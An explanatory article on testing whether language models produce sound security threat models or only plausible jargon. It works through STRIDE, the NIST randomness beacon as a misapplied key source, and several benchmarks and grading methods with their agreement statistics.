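# Testing whether language models produce sound security threat models or plausible jargon

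## What a threat model is, and how expert-sounding advice can be wrong

A threat model is a reasoned account of what a system does, how it could fail or be attacked, what its makers will do about that, and whether the work is good enough. Threat modeling is best done while the system is still easy to change. Security engineers have produced threat models for decades. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also produce them within seconds and in an expert's vocabulary.

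An answer can name real tools, describe their properties accurately and still recommend something that protects nobody. A reader who doesn't know the tools has little chance of noticing, and an examiner who only looks for the right terms will give the answer full marks. Testing for this failure requires some idea of what sound reasoning about threats looks like and the different ways it goes wrong.

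### Four questions and six kinds of threat

Much current threat modeling starts from four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains his wording. People answer "What are we working on?" by describing the system, often with a data flow diagram, which shows the users, programs and data stores and uses arrows for the information that passes between them. Shostack objects to the variant "What are we building?" because it leads people to review the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. He kept technical terms out of "What can go wrong?" so that people who have never heard of a formal threat category can still answer.

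Teams can answer his next question, "What are we going to do about it?", with more than a technical fix. They can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. Shostack's example is a team that decides not to collect pictures of identity documents at signup, because protecting them is a heavy burden and nobody uses them again. "Did we do a good job?" covers whether the work was both effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by a group of practitioners, uses "good enough job" instead. Shostack thinks that wording is useful for beginners but takes attention away from the long run.

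STRIDE is the best-known aid for finding what can go wrong. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, set it out for Microsoft's product teams as a list of six threat types: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Each type breaks one property that a secure system needs, and Shostack published a chart of the pairs while he worked at Microsoft. For example, spoofing breaks authentication, tampering breaks integrity, and information disclosure breaks confidentiality. An analyst goes through the data flow diagram element by element and considers which types apply. In the usual mapping, a running program is open to all six types and an outside user only to spoofing and repudiation.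 *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, reproduces this mapping. The categories overlap, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes, since an intruder who gains an administrator's rights can often tamper with data as well. STRIDE helps analysts remember what to consider, but it provides no check on whether their entries are right, and anybody can fill in all six categories.

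Whether an entry in a threat model is real or filler depends mostly on the description of the system and the assumptions that come with it. Scandariato and colleagues give the example of a system that sends everything unencrypted. Threats that exploit weaknesses in its encryption protocol don't apply, and an analyst who lists them has made a mistake. But in practice people leave such assumptions implicit, as *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) notes, and a two-line question to a chatbot may contain none of them.

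### Building blocks and their conditions

Plans for dealing with a threat often rely on a primitive, a basic cryptographic building block such as a cipher, a random generator or a hash function (which turns any input into a short fingerprint of fixed length). A primitive is secure only under stated conditions. A digital signature shows who signed a message as long as the signing key stays secret. Many ciphers need a nonce, a value that a program must use only once with a given key. They lose much of their protection if the program repeats it, and this mistake also appears in model-written code. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a hash function's output is indistinguishable from random when the input is unpredictable. If the input is predictable, the function still runs normally, but that guarantee no longer holds.

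In conditions like these, "unpredictable" means unpredictable to a particular attacker at a particular moment, and "secret" means secret from a particular set of people. So advice that names a primitive is sound only if the primitive's conditions hold against the attacker in question. If they don't hold, or if the primitive never provided the property the advice claims, the result is a misapplied primitive.

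### A worked example: the NIST randomness beacon

A randomness beacon is a public service that releases fresh random numbers on a schedule. The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put a prototype online on 5 September 2013. Version 1.0, as NIST describes it, published 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value came with a sequence number, a time stamp, a digital signature and the hash of the value before it. Even NIST could not change an old value undetected, because the hashes that followed would no longer match.

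NIST has since replaced version 1.0. On its project page, *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, last updated in February 2025, NIST labels the current service "Version 2.0 Beta" and a work in progress. The interval is still 60 seconds and the length 512 bits. The page also lists the specification by Kelsey and colleagues as a draft, although NIST had planned a final version for 2022.

The pages for both versions of the NIST Randomness Beacon carry a warning in capitals: "DO NOT USE BEACON GENERATED VALUES AS SECRET CRYPTOGRAPHIC KEYS." René Peralta, one of the project's researchers, made the same point on the first slide after the title in his talk *The NIST Randomness Beacon*. The beacon's properties sound like a specification for a good key. Its values are uniform (every string of 512 bits is equally likely), nobody outside can predict them before release, and a standards body signs them.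 But a key must also never become known to the attacker, and the beacon's values are public. Hackaday's *NIST Randomness Beacon* (2014) calls them phenomenal random numbers that are not secret at all. The documentation of NistBeacon, a Python library for the service, says that anyone can fetch an old value with only its time stamp.

Suppose a developer encrypts a file with the beacon value for the minute in which the program ran. An attacker who knows this only has to try the values for the minutes when the program might have run, rather than every 512-bit key. If there are 2^n such minutes, the key's real strength is n bits.

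| What the attacker knows about the time | Candidate keys | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The exact minute | 1 | 0 bits |
| The day | 24 × 60 = 1,440 | about 10.5 bits |
| The year | 365 × 1,440 = 525,600 | about 19 bits |
| Only that it was between September 2013 and December 2026 | about 7 million, if the service never missed a minute | just under 23 bits |

A program that tries a million keys a second would get through the whole year in about half a second. Each pulse (the beacon's name for one release) contains more than one field that somebody might take for "the" random number, but that adds only about one bit. A common key length is 128 bits, and each extra bit doubles the work. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows where the key came from, which is fair because anyone who reads the source code will know, and so will anyone who asks the same chatbot the same question and gets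 the same advice.

Hashing the beacon value first and using the result as the key does not fix the problem, though it looks like an obvious repair. The result looks nothing like the published number, but the attacker can apply the same public function to each of the 1,440 candidates and still has only 1,440 keys to try. In the terms that Kelsey and colleagues use, the input is not unpredictable to this attacker, so the condition on the hash function fails. Mixing in a value that really is secret would help, but then the security would come from that value, and the developer could have left the beacon out.

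A public lottery faces a different attacker. It has to convince losing players that nobody fixed the draw, so the danger is someone who knows or steers the numbers *beforehand*. Everyone should know them afterwards, so the beacon's properties fit the problem. Kelsey and colleagues give a recipe for this kind of use, with the example of choosing which polling places to audit after an election. The organisers first write a statement specifying which beacon and which future minute they will use, the list of polling places, the selection program, and what happens if the beacon fails at that minute. They publish the hash of the program and the statement. When the minute comes, they hash the statement's hash together with the beacon's output and feed the result, called the seed, to the program. Anyone can later repeat the calculation and check that it picks the same places.

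The hash function that was useless for hiding a key works in this recipe because it only has to tie the result to the statement. NIST's project page lists other uses of the same type, including forming groups in clinical trials, assigning court cases to judges and picking officials for financial audits.

Even in the lottery, organisers who announce nothing in advance could go through the values from many minutes until they find one they like, so Kelsey and colleagues recommend noon, Universal Time, as the default when there is no prior announcement. Someone inside NIST might also learn a value early, which the draft specification lists among an attacker's possible goals. Its remedy is to combine two beacons under separate management, each of which commits to its next random value before it can see the other's. The combined result remains secure as long as at least one of the two operators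 is honest.

### Four faults that look alike on the page

People got the beacon wrong long before chatbots did. In a thread on Cryptography Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, apparently from 2014, one answer tells readers to keep the beacon away from cryptography. That is correct advice about keys, but the reason given is that the service is a prototype still under research, which suggests that a finished beacon might be suitable. The real reason is that everybody can read the values, which would also be true of a finished beacon. The answer that the questioner accepted proposes using a beacon value as a signing key or as the key for an HMAC (a keyed checksum on a message) to prove that the message is no older than the value. It is right about the timing, since nobody outside the service could have computed the checksum before the value came out. But such a checksum normally also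 shows who produced it, and it can't do that when everybody knows the key.

A single mark of "right" or "wrong" is too coarse for either answer, so it helps to separate four faults. This classification is this reference's own and doesn't come from a standard.

| Fault | An example with the beacon | How a grader can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact | "NIST releases each value only to the user who requests it." | Look it up |
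| A true fact applied to the wrong problem | "Beacon values are unpredictable 512-bit numbers, so today's makes a strong encryption key." | Check the primitive's conditions against the attacker in question |
| A missing threat | A lottery plan that lets the organisers choose the minute after the fact | Compare the answer with an independent list of threats |
| A generic list | "Attackers may impersonate users or alter data. Use strong encryption and monitor access." | Put a different system's name in and see whether anything has to change |

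False facts are the easiest errors to catch. A true fact used in the wrong place is harder to catch, because a grader can verify every factual statement in the answer and still miss that the conclusion doesn't follow. Most misapplied primitives are errors of this kind. The prototype answer is similar, because its recommendation is sound but the reason it gives doesn't support it. A grader who marks only the recommendation will pass it, and the error becomes apparent when someone asks what to do once the beacon leaves beta.

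When a threat model omits a threat, nothing in the text shows the reader that it is missing. This is a large part of why polished answers are hard to judge without a reference list of threats, and why the verdict depends on the reader. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* calls one model-written threat model just credible enough to convince a non-expert that it is fine.

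Automatic tools were producing generic threat lists before chatbots. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024), in *I’m Getting Information that I Can Act on Now*, gave 15 participants, mostly software engineers and security experts, the reports that two threat modeling tools had produced for an online vaccination-record system. In the report from one tool, OWASP Threat Dragon, 102 of the 133 threats were generic, with descriptions that did little more than name a STRIDE category. These entries weren't exactly false, since a vaccination database does face spoofing, but the same is true of nearly every system with a login, and participants said they could not act on them. Six of the 15 never noticed that the report also contained more detailed threats, which Jawad and colleagues attribute to the mass of generic entries at the start and the long scroll through the list. The report from the other tool,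 made by Microsoft, was more specific because it tied each threat to a particular connection in the system.

One answer can have several of these faults, and they need different remedies. A better-informed model might stop making false claims but still misapply true facts.

### Recall, precision and agreement between graders

To turn such judgements into numbers, researchers borrow two measures from the study of search engines. Recall is the share of the reference threats that an answer finds. Precision is the share of the answer's threats that are real. Written out:

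- recall = correct threats found ÷ (correct threats found + threats missed)
- precision = correct threats found ÷ (correct threats found + wrong threats listed)

Scandariato and colleagues measured both precision and recall in a study of people, which gives a rough human baseline. In the main part of the study, 41 final-year master's students in computer science worked in ten teams and applied STRIDE to a digital publishing system. A threat counted as correct if it matched an entry in a published catalogue of threats, applied under the stated assumptions, and came with a realistic description. On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, missed 38.7 and listed 4.9 wrong ones. Averaged over the teams, about 81% of the threats a team listed were correct (precision), and a team found about 36% of the threats it should have found (recall).

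The averages hide very different approaches. One team listed 16 correct threats and one wrong one but missed 44, for a precision of 94% and a recall of 27%. Another listed 53 correct threats and 15 wrong ones and missed only two, for a precision of 78% and a recall of 96%. Either measure alone would mislead, because a cautious answer with three safe items can reach perfect precision, and a long enough list can raise recall just by covering more threats. A generic list could score well this way with a lenient grader, though requiring a realistic description is some defence. Recall also depends on the reference list, since in this study a genuine threat missing from the catalogue could not count as correct.

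Both measures depend on a grader's judgment of what is correct, so it matters whether a second grader would agree. Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent graders' marks match. In the students' case, two security experts separately reviewed 260 threats and disagreed on fewer than 4% of them.

Raw agreement of this kind flatters the graders when one verdict is much more common than the other. The experts accepted 211 of the 260 threats, or 81%. Two graders who each accepted 81% at random, without reading anything, would still agree about 69% of the time. The statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

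κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the experts agreed on 96% of the threats, kappa would be (0.96 − 0.69) ÷ (1 − 0.69), or about 0.87, which is high. But before they marked anything, the two had met and agreed on which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, so they had already settled much of what they might have disagreed about.

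## Choosing questions that separate recall from application

Graders can only mark mistakes that the questions give a model a chance to make. A model that has seen NIST's page on its randomness beacon can describe the public values that the beacon publishes, but it might still recommend the beacon when asked where a program should get its secret encryption keys. A test with only description questions would miss this mistake.

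Test designers mostly choose among multiple-choice questions, false claims for the model to reject, written proofs, and practical tasks whose result a program can check. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same 17 models on all of these except false claims. It is a cryptography benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, and has 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 practical challenges and 30 proof problems. Wang and colleagues estimate that the benchmark took their experts 546 hours, or a little over one hour per multiple-choice question, two per practical challenge and three per proof.

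### Picking the right option

The multiple-choice questions come from university exams and public practice sites, and the experts reworded all of them. One question gives an RSA public key and the two prime factors of its modulus, and asks which formula yields the secret key. OpenAI's o3 missed 3 of the 135 questions, and even the weakest model got 84.4% right. The best of three doctoral students in cryptography answered 127 (94.1%) correctly with a textbook, a calculator and up to 12 hours.

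A low score here would be a good reason to distrust a model, but a high score shows only that it recognises the right answer when shown it, not that it would recall the relevant condition when a design depends on it and nobody has mentioned it. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that scores are now so close to the maximum that they no longer separate strong models from each other.

The method of counting matters too. Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, asked four of their five models each multiple-choice question eight times. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If c of the n collected answers are correct, then

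pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that is right in four of eight tries has a pass@1 of 0.5, a pass@3 of about 0.93 and a pass@5 of exactly 1, since any five answers must include a correct one. That is a fair measure for a programmer who can run five attempts and keep the one that works. Somebody asking for security advice usually asks once and can't tell which answer to keep, so pass@1 is closer to their situation. GPT-4o mini's score on questions from the internet rose from 0.70 at pass@1 to 0.82 at pass@5 when Siddiq and colleagues set it to vary its answers more.

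Multiple choice also hides guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question loses nothing by picking one, and will be right a quarter of the time. If it knows 80 answers in 100 and guesses the other 20, it scores about 85, and the score doesn't show which five were lucky guesses. To measure how often a model guesses, a test has to let it decline to answer and count those cases separately. This matters for advice because a reader can't tell which parts the model knows and which it has guessed.

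### Rejecting a false claim

An early test of security advice started from errors instead. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) reviewed about 400 academic papers on what ordinary users believe and extracted 122 distinct misconceptions, such as "Websites that use HTTPS are trustworthy." HTTPS encrypts the connection, but fraudulent sites can use it too. On 14 and 15 March 2023, they presented each misconception to ChatGPT and Google's Bard, opening with "I've heard of this claim", then stating the claim and asking whether it was true.

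On a single try, the two chatbots endorsed 21.3% of the misconceptions on average. The rate rose to 32.6% when Chen and colleagues repeated or paraphrased the questions. With paraphrases, the chatbots took at least two different positions on 44.7% of the misconceptions, so the wording of a question could change the advice. When the researchers asked for sources, 67.7% of ChatGPT's web addresses and 21.2% of Bard's were invalid. Both chatbots are long out of date, so these percentages don't describe current models.

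Every claim in the set was false, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. Even without this flaw, a question of this form gives away part of the answer, because the user has already picked out the doubtful belief. People who are about to make a mistake don't usually know which of their assumptions to ask about. Some later tests use questions that people really asked, taken from Reddit in HelpBench and from real chats in others.

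Siddiq and colleagues measured how telling models that code is vulnerable affects their answers. They showed models 100 pieces of vulnerable Python code, and graders scored the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5 mini averaged 4.90 when told that the code contained at least one vulnerability and asked to identify it, but 4.08 when asked whether there were any vulnerabilities. The difference was small for the other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, averaged 4.33 with the hint and 4.21 without it at the lower of two randomness settings. Because all 100 pieces were vulnerable, the comparison doesn't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm over secure code.

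### Defining a concept, then using it

Another way to separate recall from application is to test both on the same concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* and found a wide gap. They argue that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and regular, so a handful of well-chosen questions can expose them. For example, somebody who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

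Mancoridis and colleagues define X as the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each text in X as valid (1) or not (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must equal f\*. Passing the keystone therefore proves understanding only for someone whose interpretation is in F_h. A model may hold an interpretation that no person would, so it could agree with f\* on all of S and still differ elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding.

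"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example under constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

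The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55. They doubled the error rate so that 1 would represent chance, since random guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions wrong.

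A separate check needs no experts. The researchers had a model produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it in a fresh query whether the text was an example. After undoing the same doubling, models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, disputes the premise that people who can define a concept can use it, since students often memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams. It also objects that nobody gave the same tasks to people, so the size of the human gap is unknown, and it calls the doubling a way to make the numbers look bigger. The complaint about the missing human baseline is fair, and Mancoridis and colleagues answer it only with examples of errors that they think no person who understood the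 concept would make. But the post overcorrects for the doubling by halving all three rates, although the paper says that only the yes-or-no task was scaled. Its writer still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that the human rate would be below 20 to 30%.

Language model benchmarks often lack a human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of these benchmarks, counted 305 papers without one and 146 with one.

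*CORE* (2025), a paper on training models in mathematics, has similar evidence but starts from the failures. Researchers took exercises that GPT-4o had failed through conceptual errors and asked it to explain the concept involved. In most cases it recited the definition and properties correctly. None of this work is about security, and the models are old by now, so the percentages don't carry over to a current model's advice on keys. But a correct definition is still weak evidence of correct use, and readers rely on that evidence when a chatbot explains a primitive well and then recommends it.

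### Proofs and practical challenges

To write a proof, a model must apply definitions step by step, and graders can mark each step separately. Wang and colleagues took their 30 problems from the homework and exams of cryptography courses taught between 2023 and 2025, and none had been online. In one problem, the model must prove that there is no universal hardcore bit. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and a hardcore bit is one bit of information about the input that stays unpredictable to anyone who sees only the output. The model must show that no single rule for choosing this bit works for every one-way function.

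The standard trick is to build a function that includes the bit in its output. The rubric gives two of the five points for such a construction, one for showing that the bit is no longer hardcore, and two for proving that the new function is still one-way. So a model that only remembers the trick can get three points, but it must also prove that the new function is one-way to get all five.

The errors on these problems come closest to the beacon mistake. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret string, the seed, into a longer string that nobody can feasibly tell from a random one. Several models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, had this definition but proposed generators that reveal the seed, and claimed that these met it. Some of the generators print the seed twice. Anyone can detect this by comparing the two halves of the output, which in a truly random string of 2n bits match with probability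 1 in 2^n. Others print the seed followed by the output of another generator. An observer can read the seed from the first half, run the inner generator on it and check the rest.

Another problem required a public-key encryption scheme with a proof of its security. Fifteen of the 17 models constructed a correct scheme, but none gave a complete proof.

To score so many proofs, Wang and colleagues used two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model marked every proof three times against the experts' rubric and reference solution, and the final score was the average of the six marks. On 306 proofs that experts had also marked, the models' scores and the experts' scores had a correlation of about 0.90. That is high, but a grader that gave every proof one point too many would still correlate perfectly, because correlation only measures whether the scores rise and fall together.

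The practical challenges come from capture-the-flag contests, in which players get the code of a flawed encryption program and must recover a hidden text, the flag. A model could run commands and write programs, and it passed a challenge if it succeeded in any of three attempts of up to 100 actions each. Using the right vocabulary doesn't help a model pass, because a program compares its answer with the flag.

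| Part of AICrypto | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human experts | Who the experts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | about 93.4 | about 91.8 | Three doctoral students, averaged |
| Proofs | 85.4 | 94.0 | The five best scores from each exam or assignment |
| Practical challenges | 56.0 | 81.2 | The ten best participants in each contest |
| Total out of 300 | 234.8 | 267.0 | |

(The multiple-choice figures in the table are the totals minus the other two parts.) Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest total of any model. It scored 32.2 points below the experts, and 25.2 of those points came from the practical challenges. The human figures come from people who finished in the top ten of a contest, so they had by definition done well on its problems. An ordinary working cryptographer would probably have scored lower.

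The three parts of AICrypto seem to measure different skills, not just the same skill at different levels of difficulty. Humans did slightly worse than the best models on multiple choice but far better on the practical challenges. If the challenges were just harder, whoever was ahead on the easy questions should have stayed ahead. This comparison would be stronger if the same people had taken all three parts. There is also some evidence that the skills overlap, since the same two models led on proofs and on practical challenges. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines whether tests of supposedly different abilities can be told apart across 56 benchmarks, notes that one general ability may drive many of the scores.

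The models' failures in the challenges also look like failures of application. In one, o4-mini-high tried an attack that works only when a secret number has a special form, without first checking whether the number had that form. In another, a model kept trying standard methods and never analysed the weakness the challenge was built around. Wang and colleagues describe this as reliance on pattern matching.

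A recovered flag is hard evidence that the model solved the problem, though possibly by trial and error. A failure is less clear, since it might come from bad arithmetic rather than a misunderstood primitive. Contest players also know in advance that the system is breakable, much as with the hint about vulnerable code, whereas a chatbot asked to review a design has no such assurance.

All 17 models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Models have since solved open research problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that are far harder than any course exercise, so the scores of 85% on the proofs and 56% on the challenges should not be taken as the limits of current models. The list of errors will probably remain useful longer than the scores, as a guide to what a grader should look for.

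### When a threat report earns full marks

Siddiq and colleagues tried to cover the whole range from recall to design. They arranged their tasks by Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research that ranks mental work in six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. They tested the lower levels with multiple-choice questions, course quizzes and the vulnerable code. Five models wrote threat reports on 26 small web applications for "evaluating" and did 12 assignments from a university course for "creating".

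Their main conclusion is that models do well at recall and much worse at the higher levels. The results for GPT-5 mini, the strongest model, don't fit this well. It got 84% and 88% on the two sets of multiple-choice questions and 92.8 out of 100 on the threat reports. Either it is better at analysing threats than at remembering facts, or the reports were easier to score well on.

The rubric points to the second explanation. Threats make up 30 of the 100 points, and a report gets all 30 if it lists at least five distinct threats, each with an identifier, a name, a description, a STRIDE category, entry points, affected assets and a mitigation. GPT-5 mini averaged 29.77. Requiring distinct threats and, at the next level down, accurate STRIDE categories keeps out the worst filler. But a model can fill in every field for "an attacker may impersonate a user" without having learned anything about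 the application, and Jawad and colleagues found this sort of generic entry useless to developers.

The rubric also doesn't penalize omissions. The students in the study by Scandariato and colleagues faced about 60 reference threats, so five correct ones would have meant a recall of 8%. The web applications were much smaller, so the comparison is rough, but a count of five doesn't show how much a report missed. Checking the report against a list of known vulnerabilities would. Siddiq and colleagues chose these applications partly because their vulnerabilities were already documented, which they say helped them evaluate the answers. But the criteria for the 30 points don't require a report to include any of those vulnerabilities.

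One of the course projects covered threat modelling and web security. Llama 3.1 was the weakest model on the reports with fewer than 50 points, but it got the best score on this project. It scored 8.5 out of 10 at the lower randomness setting and 3.5 at the higher one. GPT-5 mini got 6.5. With only one answer per setting, nobody can tell how much of this is skill and how much is luck.

The human graders didn't agree closely either. On samples of the quiz and code answers, two of the researchers reached kappas of only 0.41 and 0.42 before a senior colleague settled the differences. These values don't cover the threat reports, where the criteria "thorough" and "well-written" are even more subjective.

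The most useful result for judging security advice may be the list of 51 recurring misconceptions that Siddiq and colleagues compiled from the weak answers. Models presented HTTPS as a defence against malicious scripts in a web page, treated the hash function MD5 as encryption, and accepted random generators as secure even when they were not made for cryptography or were seeded with the current time. Seeding a generator with the current time creates the same weakness as taking a key from the beacon.

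### Leaked questions, wording and model versions

A well-designed question can still produce a misleading score. *Chasing Shadows*, which Evertz, Risse and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, looked for nine pitfalls in all 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the instances found.

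If a model has seen the test questions in training, it can answer application questions from memory, so the test no longer separates recall from application. Evertz and colleagues found that such leakage had affected, or probably affected, 65.2% of the papers. To measure its effect, they trained a small model to spot vulnerable code and added a fifth of the test questions to its training data. Its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. But when they asked seven commercial and open models to complete 100 code functions and 100 developers' notes from one popular set of vulnerabilities, none reproduced any of them. Making a test set public therefore risks leakage, but doesn't prove that a model has memorised it.

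AICrypto's best protection against memorisation is its unpublished proof problems. For the multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues searched the web for matching strings of words and found little overlap. This mostly confirms that they had reworded the questions, since a model may have memorised the underlying fact in a different wording. Siddiq and colleagues also paraphrased their questions and concede that leakage could still have inflated the recall scores. The models did worse on AICrypto's practical challenges when official solutions were online. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of these and 68% of the others. This is evidence against memorisation, unless the challenges with published solutions were also harder.

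Sensitivity to wording, which Chen and colleagues had already observed in 2023, affected 31.9% of the papers. The researchers had typically used one fixed prompt for all models. A model may get a question wrong under one phrasing and right under another, so a single prompt can make it look less or more knowledgeable than it is. Evertz and colleagues therefore recommend varying the prompt and reporting how much the results change.

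The most common fault, and the easiest to avoid, was failing to identify the model precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work. This happened in 73.6% of the papers, and none of these mentioned the problem. A name like "GPT-4" covers several versions, and one paper on detecting hate speech had given only that name. When Evertz and colleagues reran its method on three versions, it caught 82% of hateful posts with one, 62% with another and 41% with the third. Wang and colleagues list dated versions for most of their models. Chen and colleagues could only reach Bard through its public website, so for that half of their study they report only the name and two days in March 2023.

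## Having experts grade the answers

A program can check whether a model has recovered a flag, but chatbots usually answer requests for security advice with several paragraphs of prose, which an expert has to read. Experts may disagree about the same answer, so researchers write down beforehand what graders should look for. Some write one codebook, a set of definitions that graders apply to every answer. Others write a separate rubric for each question, listing what the answer must include or leave out, with points for each item.

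### One codebook for all the answers

Prakash, Lee and colleagues used a codebook to grade language models' answers to security questions in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (2025), which NYU's *AI advice in the real world* summarises. They collected ordinary users' questions in seven areas of security, along with sources of authoritative answers. Over six months, researchers marked 900 answers from OpenAI's GPT models for accuracy, thoroughness, relevance and directness. An accurate answer can still fail on thoroughness if it leaves out something the user needs, and a thorough one can fail on directness if the user has to search for the main point.

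Of the 900 answers, 98% were relevant, but only 73% were fully accurate and 68% thorough. Only 415 (46%) passed on all four criteria. A reader who checked only for relevance would have accepted almost every answer.

The graders reached kappas of 0.73 for accuracy, 0.63 for thoroughness and 0.76 for directness. Suppose thoroughness was graded yes or no and two graders each passed 68% of the answers. They would agree by chance on 0.68² + 0.32², or 56%, and a kappa of 0.63 would mean that they actually agreed on about 84%. On roughly one answer in six, they would disagree about whether something important was missing. Siddiq and colleagues' graders agreed less closely, although they also shared written criteria.

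Some answers in the study also recommended real tools for the wrong job, such as a VPN (virtual private network) against phishing. A VPN encrypts traffic between a device and the VPN company's server, but a phishing victim types the password into a fraudulent site, and the VPN carries it to the fraudster like any other data. Other answers treated HTTPS as proof that a site is trustworthy, one of the misconceptions that Chen and colleagues had presented to chatbots in 2023.

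A third mix-up in some answers was between zero-knowledge proofs and "zero-knowledge encryption". A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. "Zero-knowledge encryption" is a selling point of some storage services and password managers, and means that the company doesn't hold the key to its customers' data. A reader who knows neither term would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

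The answers date from 2024, so the percentages are history and don't give the error rate of a current model. The method has lasted better. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, adapted it to questions from people whose partners or former partners use technology to spy on them or harass them. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for victims of abuse, Ruth and Aimee. For each answer, the graders went through these steps:

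1. Two researchers separately looked for authoritative sources on the question and then agreed on a list, about three per question. These were mostly organisations that support victims, but for a question about one spyware product they used the maker's own documentation.
2. They compared the answer with those sources and used their own expertise where the sources fell short.
3. They rated accuracy and completeness as complete, partial or minimal, and marked the answer safe or not safe.
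4. They wrote down what was wrong, what the correct version would be, and which important facts were missing.

Of the 268 answers they graded this way, 86% fell short on at least one of the three criteria. According to the written notes, models recommended a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment in 21 cases. One person asked about a former partner who kept trying to get into their accounts, and GPT-4o suggested a VPN to mask their IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). A VPN does mask that address, but someone guessing a password doesn't need it. In another 19 cases, models recommended securing the home Wi-Fi where that would not help, typically because the abuser lived in the same home and probably knew the password or had access to the devices. Like using the NIST beacon for keys, these recommendations rely on a tool that works only against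 a different attacker.

The separate mark for safety covers dangers that the marks for accuracy and completeness can miss. Instructions for removing spyware from a phone may be technically sound, but the person who installed it may notice and become violent. The graders recorded 80 cases in which an answer failed to warn that making changes could escalate the abuse. They asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse whether people could act on the advice, rather than judging that themselves.

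Before dividing up the work, two researchers marked the same 30 answers to check that they graded alike. Their kappas were 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety. Kappa is undefined for accuracy because both rated all 30 answers completely accurate, which makes observed and chance agreement both 1 and the formula 0 ÷ 0. The sample contained no errors, so it couldn't test whether the two researchers would recognise the same errors.

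The later marks make this more puzzling. Even the most accurate model, GPT-4o, fell short of full accuracy on 44% of the questions. If the 30 answers had been drawn at random with that error rate, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.56³⁰, or less than one in ten million. Either the 30 were unusually easy or the graders became stricter later. Each grader reviewed the other's remaining marks, which should have caught oversights, but these reviews were not independent because the reviewer had already seen the other's mark.

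### A rubric for each question

A codebook leaves it to the grader to work out what a good answer to each question would contain. Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026), in *HelpBench*, did that work in advance. They took 450 questions from Reddit posts, 50 in each of nine topics such as scams, hacked accounts and privacy tools, and reworded them to sound like somebody talking to a chatbot. Then they built and tested the rubrics:

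1. One of six researchers wrote the factual criteria for a question, drawing on their own knowledge, official support pages, sometimes a trial of the product, and a draft by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researcher could also look at two model answers. Each criterion got one, two, three or five points according to its importance.
2. A second expert on the topic checked the rubric with the first, often doing more research and making extensive changes.
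3. The team added criteria on delivery, such as tone, length and whether the most important information came first.
4. The rubric's author used it to mark one randomly chosen model answer, and a second researcher checked the marks.
5. The team wrote instructions for a model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and revised them until its marks stopped getting closer to the experts'.

The model grader then marked 40,500 answers, five from each of 18 models to every question.

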